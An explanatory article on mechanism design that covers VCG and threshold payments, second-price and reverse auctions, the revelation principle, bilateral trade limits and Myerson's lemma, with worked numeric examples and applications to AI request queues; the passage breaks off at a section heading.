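# Paying agents only when they are pivotal: VCG, threshold payments, reverse auctions and chains of intermediaries

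## Private costs and values, and what it means to be pivotal

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of auctions, tenders and other collective decisions when the participants know things that the organiser does not. Under several of its best-known rules, an agent receives or pays money only to the extent that its presence changes the outcome for the others. An agent whose report or presence changes the outcome is *pivotal*. The most famous of these rules, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, is named after three economists whose papers appeared in 1961, 1971 and 1973.

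The difficulty behind all of them is that only the participants know their own costs or values, and they have a reason to misreport them. A city that wants a bridge repaired would like to hire the firm that can do it most cheaply, but each firm has a reason to quote more than its cost. Someone selling a painting wants to sell it to the person who values it most, but each bidder has a reason to bid low. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) describes the same problem for a public agency trying to find the right price for a whole market. The agency must learn the price from buyers and sellers, who have an incentive to understate how much they would buy or supply in order to move the price in their favour. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, recounts that before 1970 economists generally believed no scheme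 could get people to reveal what public goods such as clean air were worth to them.

### The terms

An organiser has to pick one outcome, *a*, from a list. Each agent *i* has a value vᵢ(a) for each outcome, measured in money, and a cost is a negative value. The organiser cannot see these values and works from the agents' reports bᵢ, which may be false. A *mechanism* is a pair of rules, fixed in advance, that determine the outcome f(b) and the payment pᵢ from each agent based on the reports. If pᵢ is negative, the organiser pays the agent. Let b₋ᵢ be everybody's reports except agent *i*'s, and let uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) be what agent *i* ends up with given those reports and its own.

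| Term | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear utility | An agent's gain is its value for the outcome minus what it pays | uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ |
| Dominant strategy | A report that does at least as well as any other, whatever the others report | uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every b′ᵢ and b₋ᵢ |
| Truthful mechanism | Reporting one's real value or cost is a dominant strategy | uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for every vᵢ, b′ᵢ and b₋ᵢ |
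| Individually rational | No agent who reports truthfully ends up worse off than by staying out | uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 |
| Efficient | The organiser chooses the outcome with the greatest total value, net of costs | Σ vᵢ(f(v)) ≥ Σ vᵢ(a) for every a |
| Weakly budget balanced | The organiser of a sale never pays out more than it takes in | Σ pᵢ ≥ 0 |

Efficiency ignores who pays whom, because payments only move money between the parties. It depends on real values, not reported ones, as the University of British Columbia's *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism* lecture states explicitly. The organiser sees only the reports, so it can be sure of choosing the efficient outcome only if they are truthful. Weak budget balance matters for sales and for markets where the organiser stands between two sides, whereas a buyer who hires a contractor expects to pay.

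A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the others do. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, admits that the notion seems too good to be true, since in most games no player has such a move. In mechanism design, though, the designer chooses the rules of the game, and can sometimes choose them so that a dominant strategy exists.

### Three contractors and one job

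Suppose a buyer needs one job done and three contractors could do it. The work would cost contractor A 40, contractor B 55 and contractor C 70, and each knows only its own cost. The buyer runs a *reverse auction*, in which sellers report their costs and the buyer chooses among them. Here the buyer collects sealed quotes and takes the lowest, but must also decide how much to pay.

Buyers usually pay the winner what it quoted. A then has no reason to quote its real cost of 40, because it would make no profit. If A knew that the others were going to quote 55 and 70, it would quote just under 55 and make a profit of nearly 15. In practice A has to guess. If it thinks B's cost is about 65 and quotes 60, but B quotes 58, B gets the job. The work then costs B 55 when A could have done it for 40, and the extra 15 is wasted rather than going to anyone as profit.

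Under a second rule, the buyer still takes the lowest quote but pays the winner the *second-lowest* quote. If B quotes 55 and C quotes 70, A's position under the two rules is as follows.

| A asks for | A receives if the buyer pays the winner's own quote | A's gain | A receives if the buyer pays the second-lowest quote | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | −10 | 55 | 15 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 55 | 15 |
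| 54 | 54 | 14 | 55 | 15 |
| 56 | nothing | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, A's quote decides whether A gets the job but has no effect on the price, so A can quote 40 without thinking about B or C. B has no reason to lie either. To win, it would have to quote less than 40, and it would then receive 40 for work that costs it 55.

A's payment of 55 can be calculated in two ways. The first is to add A's cost to the saving A brings. Without A, the job would go to B at a cost of 55. With A it costs 40, so A saves 15 and receives 40 + 15 = 55. The second is to hold the quotes of B and C fixed and raise A's quote until A loses the job. The highest bid with which A would still win is 55, if the buyer settles a tie in A's favour. This bid is A's *threshold*.

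The saving of 15 is in the cost of the work, and the buyer's bill need not fall by the same amount. Here it does, because the buyer pays A 55 and without A would hire B and pay C's quote of 70. If C's cost were 90, A would still receive 55, but A's presence would lower the bill by 35.

Only A is pivotal. If C drops out, nothing changes. If B drops out, A still does the job, but the buyer has to pay 70. B's presence therefore saves the buyer 15, but B is paid nothing because it affects the price but not the choice of contractor.

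The two ways of reaching 55 lead to two general rules. The VCG payment is based on the difference an agent makes to the others, and it requires the organiser to choose the efficient outcome. The threshold payment is based on the turning point, and it works for any selection rule under which a winner who improves its bid still wins. The two payments are equal when there is a single job and the lowest quote wins.

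### The same rule in a sale

The example also works with the roles of buyer and seller reversed. Suppose a seller has one painting, and three collectors value it at 70, 55 and 40. If the winner pays its own bid, the first collector wants to bid just over 55. Nisan points out that giving the painting away to whoever reports the highest value would be worse, because every bidder would exaggerate without limit. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the first collector pays 55. Both readings of the payment apply here too. The first collector's win deprives the others of a painting worth 55 to one of them, and 55 is also the lowest bid with which the first collector would still win.

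Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy here, and the proof has four cases. In *Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham group the cases by whether an honest bid would win. Let *v* be the painting's value to a bidder and *r* the highest rival bid.

1. An honest bid would win (*v* > *r*), and the bidder bids more than *v*. It still wins and still pays *r*, so nothing changes.
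2. An honest bid would win, and the bidder bids less than *v*. As long as the bid stays above *r*, nothing changes. Once it falls below *r*, the bidder loses the painting and with it a gain of *v* − *r*.
3. An honest bid would lose (*v* < *r*), and the bidder bids less than *v*. It still loses and pays nothing.
4. An honest bid would lose, and the bidder bids more than *v*. Either it still loses, or it overtakes *r*, wins, and pays *r* for something worth only *v*, a loss of *r* − *v*.

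If *v* and *r* are equal, the bidder gains nothing whether it wins or loses. So no false bid does better than the honest one. This holds however the rivals chose their bids, even if they are confused or lying, but it assumes that the bidder knows what the painting is worth to it and that the bidders do not collude. Individual rationality follows because an honest winner pays *r*, which is at most *v*. The auction is also efficient, because with honest bids the highest bidder values the painting most. The same argument applies to the contractors, with cost in place of value and the inequalities reversed.

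Making the price independent of the winner's own bid is not enough to make honest bidding optimal. Vickrey considered charging the winner the *third*-highest bid and found that bidders would then bid above their values. A bidder who values the painting at 60 and faces rival bids of 70 and 40 loses with an honest bid, but wins with a bid of 75 and pays 40, for a gain of 20. Exaggerating is profitable because the price, though independent of the winner's bid, is below the winner's threshold of 70.

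### Vickrey's treatment of sales and tenders

Vickrey treated selling and buying as one problem, proposing in the opening pages of his paper to set the award price at the second-highest bid in a sale and the second-lowest in a tender. He thought tenders mattered more in practice than auctions proper, and gave construction contracts as an example. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, lists the three kinds of auction that Vickrey saw in use: the English auction, where the price rises; the sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays its own bid; and the Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone accepts it. Bidding in the English auction stops at about the second-highest value, when only one bidder is left. Vickrey wanted an equivalent sealed-bid procedure, and the second-price rule provides one.

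Vickrey argued that charging less than the top bid need not reduce the seller's revenue, because people bid more when the price is not their own bid, and in a symmetrical case the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose three bidders each have a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the winner pays its own bid. If the other two bid two thirds of their values, a bid of *x* wins with probability (3*x*/2)², so a bidder with value *v* wants to maximise (*v* − *x*)(3*x*/2)², and the best choice is *x* = 2*v*/3. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to bid two thirds of their value. (With *N* bidders the fraction is (*N* − 1)/*N*, so bids get closer to values as competition grows.) The highest of the three values is 3/4 on average, so the winner pays 1/2 on average. The second-highest value also averages 1/2, so the seller expects the same price either way.

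When bidders are unequal, the second-price rule may bring the seller more or less. Vickrey worked out a case in which one bidder's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other's is fixed at a level both know. The rule brought the seller less on average when the fixed value was above about 0.43, and more when it was below. The painting still always goes to the bidder who values it most, and bidders save the effort of studying one another. Vickrey noted that a seller could slip in a fake bid just under the top one, and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the sealed bids until all were in.

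The least practical part of Vickrey's paper, a scheme for goods that traders buy and sell in varying quantities, became its most influential. Vickrey imagined an agency that collects everyone's supply and demand schedules and computes the market-clearing price. For each successive unit, the agency pays a supplier the price that would have cleared the market if that supplier had stopped at that unit. Suppliers have no direct reason to misreport their schedules, and the same rule applies in reverse to buyers. But the agency pays suppliers more than it collects from buyers, so it runs a deficit and violates weak budget balance. Vickrey judged the scheme far too expensive. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it already contained the basic intuition behind the later work of Clarke and Groves.

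### Why it is enough to study honest rules

Organisers can use procedures other than sealed bids, including ones with many rounds, haggling or bluffing. By the *revelation principle*, a truthful rule can achieve any outcome that such a procedure achieves in equilibrium.

The proof starts with any procedure and an equilibrium of it, meaning a way of playing in which no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. A new procedure then asks each participant for its real value, and the organiser plays the old game on everyone's behalf, exactly as they would have played it with those values. Anyone who could gain by lying to the organiser could also have gained by playing the old game differently, which equilibrium rules out. In the three-bidder auction above, the organiser would ask for values, award the painting to whoever reports the highest and charge two thirds of that report. Honest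 reporting is an equilibrium of this new auction, with the same winner and price as before.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the original equilibrium. In the two-thirds auction, honesty is best if the others are honest too, which is weaker than being best whatever they do. If everyone had a dominant strategy in the original procedure, honesty is a dominant strategy in the new one. Nisan proves this version and shows that the payments stay the same.

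Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a trading plan that fails because a seller gains by lying. An item is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. Each case is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between. A seller with value 0 who reports it honestly gets 10 from the low-value buyer and 50 from the high-value one, an average of 30. If the same seller claims 80, the low-value buyer doesn't trade but the high-value one pays 90, an average of 45, so the seller lies.

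Myerson then looked for the best plan that treats the two sides alike and keeps both honest. When both traders are keen (the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100), they trade at 50. When only one is keen, they trade with probability 5/6, at 20 if the keen one is the seller and at 80 if it is the buyer. A keen seller now expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, so she no longer gains by lying. However, a worthwhile trade falls through with probability 1/12. By the revelation principle, no form of bargaining that treats the two sides alike can lower that probability in equilibrium.

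Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describes the benefit of the revelation principle as turning a problem in game theory into one in decision theory. The designer can write down the conditions for honesty and look for the best rule that meets them, without having to predict how people will play every conceivable procedure. The principle still has limits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a rule with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and participants may end up in one of those. And a procedure with several rounds may spare people from reporting everything they know, which helps when there is a lot to report.

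## The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

By the revelation principle, an organiser who wants to know what is achievable only needs to study truthful rules. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) introduced the payments used in a family of truthful rules that choose the efficient outcome. These payments work for any list of outcomes, whether the organiser is hiring a contractor, selling a painting or deciding whether to build a road.

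### The Groves scheme

The organiser collects the reports and chooses the outcome f(b) with the greatest total reported value. Each agent then receives the others' total reported value for that outcome, minus a term hᵢ(b₋ᵢ). This term may depend on the others' reports in any way, but not on the agent's own report. As a payment from the agent to the organiser, this is

pᵢ = hᵢ(b₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(f(b)).

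To see that the scheme is truthful, write out agent *i*'s gain:

uᵢ = vᵢ(f(b)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(f(b)) − hᵢ(b₋ᵢ).

The agent cannot influence the last term, so it wants the organiser to choose the outcome *a* for which vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(a) is greatest. If it reports vᵢ honestly, the organiser maximises that sum. A false report makes the organiser maximise a different sum, which cannot give the agent a better outcome and may give it a worse one. This holds even if the other agents lie, because the sum contains their reports, not their real values.

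Groves worked out the scheme for a firm whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions. Each division's manager knows things about the division that the head does not, and managers who care only about their own division's profit have a reason to send false information. Groves had the head add to each division's profit the profit that the other divisions could expect to make, given everybody's messages, and subtract a fixed charge.

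Groves compared this with two other kinds of pay. A wage for making the right decision works only if the head knows what the right decision was. A share of the firm's total profit also gives managers the right incentive, but everybody's pay suffers when one of them decides badly. Under Groves's scheme, a colleague's bad decision doesn't affect a manager's pay, although a colleague's message still can. The paper's theorem is weaker than the result proved above, because it shows only that honesty is best for each manager if the others are honest too, and it assumes that one division's circumstances reveal nothing about another's.

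### Clarke's term and the pivotal agent

The organiser still has to choose hᵢ, and a careless choice is expensive. With three collectors who value a painting at 70, 55 and 40, setting hᵢ to zero would mean paying each of the two losers 70, the winner's reported value. The usual choice goes back to Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*: hᵢ is the greatest total value that the others could reach without agent *i*. The payment becomes

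pᵢ = maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(f(b)),

which is the loss that agent *i* causes the others. If the agent's report does not change the choice, then f(b) is already the best outcome for the others, the two terms are equal and the agent pays nothing. If the report does change the choice, the agent pays the difference. So only pivotal agents pay.

The payment is never negative if the same outcomes are available with and without the agent. A contractor's payment can be negative, because a buyer cannot hire a contractor who is absent. In the earlier tender, the others' best total is −55 without contractor A and 0 with A doing the job, so A's payment is −55, which means A receives 55, as before.

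Suppose three residents must decide whether to build a road. Net of each resident's share of the cost, the road is worth 50 to the first, −30 to the second and −10 to the third. The total is 10, so they build it.

| Resident | Net value of the road | Others' total with the road | Others' best total without this resident | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +50 | −40 | 0 (no road) | 40 | 10 |
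| Second | −30 | +40 | +40 (road) | 0 | −30 |
| Third | −10 | +20 | +20 (road) | 0 | −10 |

The first resident is the only one whose report changes the decision, and so pays 40, the other two residents' combined loss from the road. Claiming a value of 500 would not change this payment, and claiming less than 40 would stop the road and forfeit a net gain of 10. The second resident could stop the road by claiming a loss of more than 40, but would then be pivotal and pay 40 to avoid a loss of 30.

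The second and third residents end up worse off than if nobody had proposed the road, so uᵢ ≥ 0 fails for them. But neither would do better by abstaining, since the road would go ahead anyway. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, say each voter has an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". They reject compensating the losers, because people who expected to lose would then exaggerate their losses. They concede that voters could use the rule to turn one person's house into a park, and suggest constitutional limits on proposals, such as a ban on proposing to take property without reasonable compensation.

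Clarke's own paper concerns how much of a public good to provide. Society first assigns each participant a share of the cost of every unit, and the shares add up to the full cost. Suppose three neighbours are buying street lamps at 12 each, with an assigned share of 4 per lamp, and the third lamp is worth 8, 3 and 2 to them. They buy it because its total value, 13, exceeds its cost. If the first neighbour had reported a value of 4, equal to the assigned share, the total would have been 9 and they would not have bought it. The first neighbour is therefore pivotal and pays the cost minus the others' values, 12 − 5 = 7. This is the neighbour's share of 4 plus the 3 that the others lose by paying 4 each for a lamp worth 3 and 2 to them. The other two pay only their shares, so the neighbours contribute 15 for a lamp that costs 12.

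The rule also extends to votes with more than two options. Tideman and Tullock give an example with these values:

| Voter | A | B | C | Choice without this voter | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | C | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | A | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | B | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | | |

Majority voting produces a cycle here because two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Adding up the amounts selects A. Voter 3 likes C best but pays 30 to get A instead of B, for a net gain of 10.

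This method requires each voter to value the options on a single money scale. Tideman and Tullock note that someone who has just paid to get from C to B is poorer, and may offer less to get from B to A. A single scale can't represent this effect of wealth, which is one way the assumption of quasilinear utility can fail.

### Why there is no other efficient and truthful rule

Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that, if agents may have any valuation whatever, every truthful rule that always chooses the efficient outcome is a Groves scheme for some choice of hᵢ. An organiser who wants any other kind of payment must therefore give up efficiency or truthfulness. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the result also holds for restricted valuations, as long as they are "smoothly connected", meaning that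 any possible valuation can be changed gradually into any other without passing through an impossible one. A convex set of valuations meets this condition.

The proof needs the condition because it changes one agent's valuation gradually while the others' reports stay fixed. Under a truthful rule, small changes in the agent's report cannot help it, so its gain changes only because the chosen outcome becomes more or less valuable to it. Adding up these changes gives the difference in gain between any two valuations, which depends only on the chosen outcomes. So if two truthful rules choose the same outcomes, their payments to the agent differ by an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The Groves scheme is a truthful rule, so every other truthful rule that chooses the same outcomes is a version of it.

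The argument fails without a connecting path. Suppose a bidder's value for a painting can only be 0 or 10, and a rival is known to value it at 4. The Groves scheme requires winning to cost the bidder 4 more than losing. But a price of 7 also gives the bidder no reason to lie, because a bidder with value 10 still gains 3 by winning and a bidder with value 0 still doesn't want the painting.

### What to do with the surplus

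Splitting the first resident's payment of 40 between the other two would give the second a reason to exaggerate their loss. If the second claimed a loss of 39 instead of 30, the road would still go ahead, but the first resident would pay 49 and the second would receive 24.50 instead of 20. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the organiser must waste the money or give it to outsiders to keep the incentives exactly right. They add that dividing it equally would hardly matter with more than about 100 voters, because usually nobody would be pivotal and there would be nothing to divide.

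Clarke also expected the surplus to be small. With *n* participants, if each person's assigned share differs from their marginal price by a fraction *D*, and demand responds to price in a standard way, the surplus is *D*²/(2(*n* − 1)) of the cost. For eleven participants and a gap of ten per cent, that is 0.05% of the cost. In Clarke's analysis, the government estimates the surplus beforehand and returns it as a lump sum that no participant's report can influence.

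An organiser can do better by using the freedom in hᵢ to give each agent a rebate that depends only on the others' reports. Suppose the collectors with values 70, 55 and 40 inherited the painting together and no outsider has a claim to the money. The winner pays 55, and each heir gets back a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. The first two heirs get 13.33 each and the third gets 18.33. This returns 45 of the 55, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. The rebates can never exceed the revenue, because removing a bidder cannot raise the second-highest bid.

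Rebates of this kind cannot always return all the revenue. Suppose two bidders can each bid 0 or 1, so the revenue is 1 if both bid 1 and 0 otherwise. To return exactly the revenue, the rebates must add up to 0 when both bid 0 and when only one bids 1. Since each bid affects only the other bidder's rebate, raising either bid from 0 to 1 must leave that rebate unchanged. The rebates therefore also add up to 0 when both bid 1, and the organiser keeps the revenue of 1. The uniqueness results imply that no other efficient and truthful rule can avoid this.

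### Trade between one seller and one buyer

Sometimes the organiser runs a deficit instead. Suppose giving up an object costs a seller 4 and a buyer values it at 10, so trade is efficient. The buyer pays 4, the cost their presence imposes on the seller, and the seller receives 10, the value their presence gives the buyer. The organiser has to cover the difference of 6, which is the entire gain from the trade. An entry fee would not help, because a buyer who values the object at less than 4 would pay the fee, get nothing and be worse off than if they had stayed out.

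Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium, rather than a dominant strategy, no individually rational rule produces every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The theorem assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent and that their possible ranges overlap. If the cost were always below 5 and the value always above 5, the two could always trade at a price of 5.

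The unavoidable loss can be modest. When the cost and the value are both uniform between 0 and 1, the best rule lets the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4, and it captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain. A fixed price of 1/2, which is truthful and needs no subsidy, captures 75%. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

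The theorem also relies on quasilinear utility. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped that assumption and found that a buyer and a seller can sometimes trade efficiently if their utility does not respond too strongly to their private information. They also cite many studies of larger markets, in which the lost gains from trade shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

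### Zero revenue and core-selecting prices

In a sale, the seller does not run a deficit but may earn nothing. Suppose a seller has two identical licences. Bidder X offers 2 for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while Y and Z each offer 2 for one licence. The efficient choice is to give one each to Y and Z, for a total value of 4. Without Y, the others could get a total value of 2, and with Y they still get 2 because Z has a licence. So Y pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does Z. The seller earns nothing, although X offered 2 for the pair. If Z had not bid, X and Y would have tied and the winner would have paid 2, so adding Z's bid reduces the seller's revenue from 2 to 0.

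X and the seller could both do better by trading at a price of 1, for instance. An outcome is in the *core* if no group consisting of the seller and some bidders could do better on its own. Csáji and Csercsik (2026), in *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks*, recall the standard result that VCG payments are in the core if each bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. This condition fails here because Y adds nothing when only X is present, since the total stays at 2, but adds 2 when X and Z are present.

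Csáji and Csercsik study the allocation of gas pipeline capacity. If every customer can buy from every source at the same price and does not care where the gas comes from, the VCG payments are always in the core. They may fall outside it if access depends on the customer, as it can when governments negotiate supply deals.

A *core-selecting* rule keeps the efficient choice and raises the payments until no group has a reason to break away. In the licence example, Y and Z must together pay at least 2, perhaps 1 each. But the uniqueness results imply that such a rule cannot be truthful. If Y claims a value of only 0.50, Y and Z still outbid X by 2.50 to 2, but Y now pays at most 0.50 and Z pays the rest. For pipelines, Csáji and Csercsik set prices from the scarcity of capacity at each point in the network. They prove that these prices are always in the core, and accept that bidders may gain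 by misreporting. A seller who cares only about efficiency has less reason to give up truthfulness for core payments. Bidders in this kind of example can also have a reason to collude, which a later section covers.

### Removing an agent or ignoring its bids

With *n* agents, the organiser must solve the selection problem once to find the outcome and up to *n* more times to find what the others could have achieved without each agent. When buyers want combinations of goods, solving it even once can take a computer very long. If the organiser uses an approximate solution instead, the mechanism is generally no longer truthful, unless the selection rule has a property that the next section describes.

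*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) deals with this burden in a queue for AI services. When a company that runs a language model receives more requests than it can process at once, it has to decide which go first. Users bid for priority. Each bid is the user's value for moving a request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving it part of the way is worth a proportional part of that. The server works faster if requests that begin with the same text run one after another, so the auction considers only queues that keep such requests together. The best of these queues orders the groups by average bid, highest first.

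VCG payments are easy to misapply here because people often describe them as comparing the outcome with what would happen if the agent were absent. Suppose the queue holds three unrelated requests with bids of 10, 6 and 2. The first user then values each request that waits behind their own at 5, the second at 3 and the third at 1. The table shows the payments when the organiser calculates them by setting a user's bid to zero but keeping the request in the queue, and when it calculates them by removing the request.

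| User | Requests behind | Payment if the organiser zeroes the bid | Payment if the organiser removes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Bids 6 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Bids 2 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

When the organiser sets a user's bid to zero, the payments are as expected. The first user holds each of the other two back by one place and pays 3 + 1 = 4. When the organiser removes the request instead, everybody ahead of it has one request fewer behind them, so their measured priority falls and each user appears to benefit the others by queuing. The company would then owe the user at the back 8, even if that user had bid nothing, so anyone could make money by submitting requests they did not care about.

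Both versions are Groves schemes, because a user's bid cannot affect the term hᵢ in either. They differ in which hᵢ the organiser picks. Harris and colleagues explain that the right comparison is with the *weakest type*, the version of the user who would gain least from taking part, which here is one who bids zero. They cite Krishna and Perry's result that payments based on this comparison raise the most revenue of any truthful and individually rational rule that chooses the same queue. In an ordinary sale the two comparisons agree, because a bidder who bids zero affects the others no more than one who does not take part.

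Harris and colleagues also avoid most of the extra optimisation. Setting a user's bids to zero can only move that user's groups of requests back, so it is enough to find which groups would overtake them and add up what those groups would gain. The search is quick because the groups are already in order of average bid. In experiments, the auction raised the total value to users, compared with a queue that ignored bids, by 12 to 18.6% when users' values were independent and by up to 100% when they were not. The average wait hardly changed. Sorting by bid without keeping similar requests together lengthened the average wait by as much as twelve times. However, honest bidding is only optimal for a single batch of requests, and a user with a fixed budget for many batches may have to bid less than their true value.

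*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG payments to route requests among AI agents that belong to different operators. An intermediary program predicts how well, how fast and at what cost each agent would handle each request, then picks the matching with the greatest total value net of costs. A client pays the cost of the agent that serves it plus the loss that its request causes the other clients. If one agent has room for one request, serving either of two clients costs 3, and the clients value the service at 10 and 8, the first client gets it and pays 3 + (8 − 3) = 8. In simulations, the system cut the average cost of service by 35% and the delay by a factor of up to 2.9 compared with other routing methods.

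Liu and colleagues treat only the clients as strategic. They take the agents' costs as known, because the intermediary measures usage itself. Each client then pays at least what its service costs, so the system can cover its costs. If the agents could misreport their costs and the organiser also paid them by the VCG rule, the organiser could face the same deficit as in the trade between the seller with cost 4 and the buyer with value 10.

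## Threshold payments and Myerson's lemma

VCG payments require finding the efficient outcome, which can take too long, and a seller who wants revenue may prefer a different outcome. If a single number describes each agent, the organiser can use any monotone rule and make it truthful with threshold payments. This follows from Myerson's lemma, which Myerson (1981) proved in *Optimal Auction Design* while looking for the auction that earns a seller the most.

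### The lemma and its proof

A single number vᵢ describes agent *i* if the agent values an outcome at vᵢ times the quantity xᵢ it receives. The quantity can be a number of clicks on an advertisement, a chance of winning, or, in the sale of a painting, 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else.

1. Payments that make a selection rule truthful exist if and only if the rule is monotone: xᵢ never falls when agent *i* raises its bid and the others keep theirs.
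2. For a monotone rule, the payments are unique up to a term that depends only on the others' bids.

To prove it, fix the others' bids and write x(b) and p(b) for what the agent receives and pays when it bids *b*. Take two possible values, *y* and a higher one, *z*. An agent with value *z* must not gain by bidding *y*, and an agent with value *y* must not gain by bidding *z*:

z·x(z) − p(z) ≥ z·x(y) − p(y)

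y·x(y) − p(y) ≥ y·x(z) − p(z)

Rearranging the two inequalities gives a lower and an upper limit on the difference in payment:

y·[x(z) − x(y)] ≤ p(z) − p(y) ≤ z·[x(z) − x(y)]

The extra quantity must cost enough that the low type declines it and little enough that the high type buys it. Since *y* is less than *z*, this is possible only if x(z) is at least x(y), so a truthful rule must be monotone.

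The same inequalities determine the payments. Let u(v) = v·x(v) − p(v) be the gain of an honest agent with value *v*. In terms of *u*, the inequalities become

(z − y)·x(y) ≤ u(z) − u(y) ≤ (z − y)·x(z)

Now divide the range from 0 to *v* into tiny steps and add up the changes in *u*. Both limits approach the area under the curve x, so u(v) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds, and therefore

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds − u(0)

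The organiser can choose only u(0), and usually sets it to zero so that an agent with no value for the goods pays nothing.

These payments make every monotone rule truthful. An agent with value *v* who bids a higher amount *b* gets utility u(b) − (b − v)·x(b). Compared with bidding honestly, this changes the agent's utility by ∫ᵥᵇ x(s) ds − (b − v)·x(b), which cannot be positive because x(s) never exceeds x(b) for *s* between *v* and *b*. The argument for bidding too low is the same.

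Suppose a search engine has two advertising slots, which attract 10 and 8 clicks an hour, and gives the better slot to the highest bidder. An advertiser values a click at 5, and its rivals bid 3 and 2. It gets no clicks if it bids below 2, 8 if it bids between 2 and 3, and 10 if it bids above 3. If it bids 5, the formula gives a payment of 50 − (8 × 1 + 10 × 2) = 22. That is 2 for each of the first 8 clicks and 3 for each of the other 2, so the advertiser pays for each click the lowest bid that would have won it. Search engines have often used a simpler rule that charges the next-highest bid for every click, or 30 in total here. Under that rule the advertiser gains 20 by bidding its true value, but 24 by bidding 2.50 and taking the lower slot.

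### Sellers, and the case of winning or losing

For sellers the signs reverse. Let *c* be a seller's cost per unit of work and w(c) the amount of work it gets when it reports *c*. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001), proved that truthful payments exist if and only if w never rises with the reported cost. If honest sellers must never make a loss, the buyer can pay

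P(c) = c·w(c) + ∫_c^∞ w(s) ds

The first term covers the seller's cost and the second is its profit. The integral has to be finite. If a buyer would hire a seller at any price, no payment is high enough, since it would have to exceed every cost the seller might report. Archer and Tardos meet this problem in a network whose links must carry as much traffic as possible, and suggest ignoring links that report a very small capacity. A buyer hiring a contractor can solve it by setting a maximum price.

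When an agent either wins or loses, the formulas for a winner's payment reduce to a threshold *t*. A buyer's curve x jumps from 0 to 1 at *t*, so a winning buyer pays v − (v − t) = t. A seller's curve drops from 1 to 0 at *t*, so a winning seller receives c + (t − c) = t, as contractor A did in the earlier tender.

Myerson's version of the lemma uses a weaker kind of truthfulness, in which honesty is each bidder's best strategy if it expects the others to be honest. It requires that a bidder's chance of winning, averaged over the values the others might have, not fall as the bidder's value rises. Archer and Tardos proved the stronger version, in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Li, Hao and Zhao (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions*, describe this as a rediscovery of Myerson's condition and point out that the lemma needs to change when a bidder's threshold depends on whom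 it invites.

### Monotone rules for goals other than efficiency

Archer and Tardos studied how to assign jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows its speed. VCG payments do not apply because the goal is not to maximize total value. The lemma reduces the problem to finding a good monotone rule, but some common rules are not monotone. One assigns jobs from largest to smallest, giving each to the machine that would finish it first. With jobs of size 2, 1.1 and 1.1 and two machines of almost equal speed, the slightly faster machine gets the job of size 2 and the slower one gets the other two, a total of 2.2. The faster machine could get more work by claiming to be slower than the other, so no payment makes this rule truthful.

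They first divide the jobs among the machines as if jobs could be split, then give each split job to one of its machines at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. They randomize only to make the rule monotone, so that a machine's expected work falls when it claims to be slower. The schedule takes at most three times as long as the best one.

Sometimes monotonicity makes the outcome worse. If some jobs matter more than others, the best schedule may put a small, important job on the fast machine and a large, unimportant one on the slow machine. A truthful rule cannot always do this, because it must not give a machine less work when that machine becomes faster. Archer and Tardos show that when jobs differ in importance, every truthful rule is in some cases about 15% worse than the best schedule, even with unlimited computing time.

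### The greedy auction

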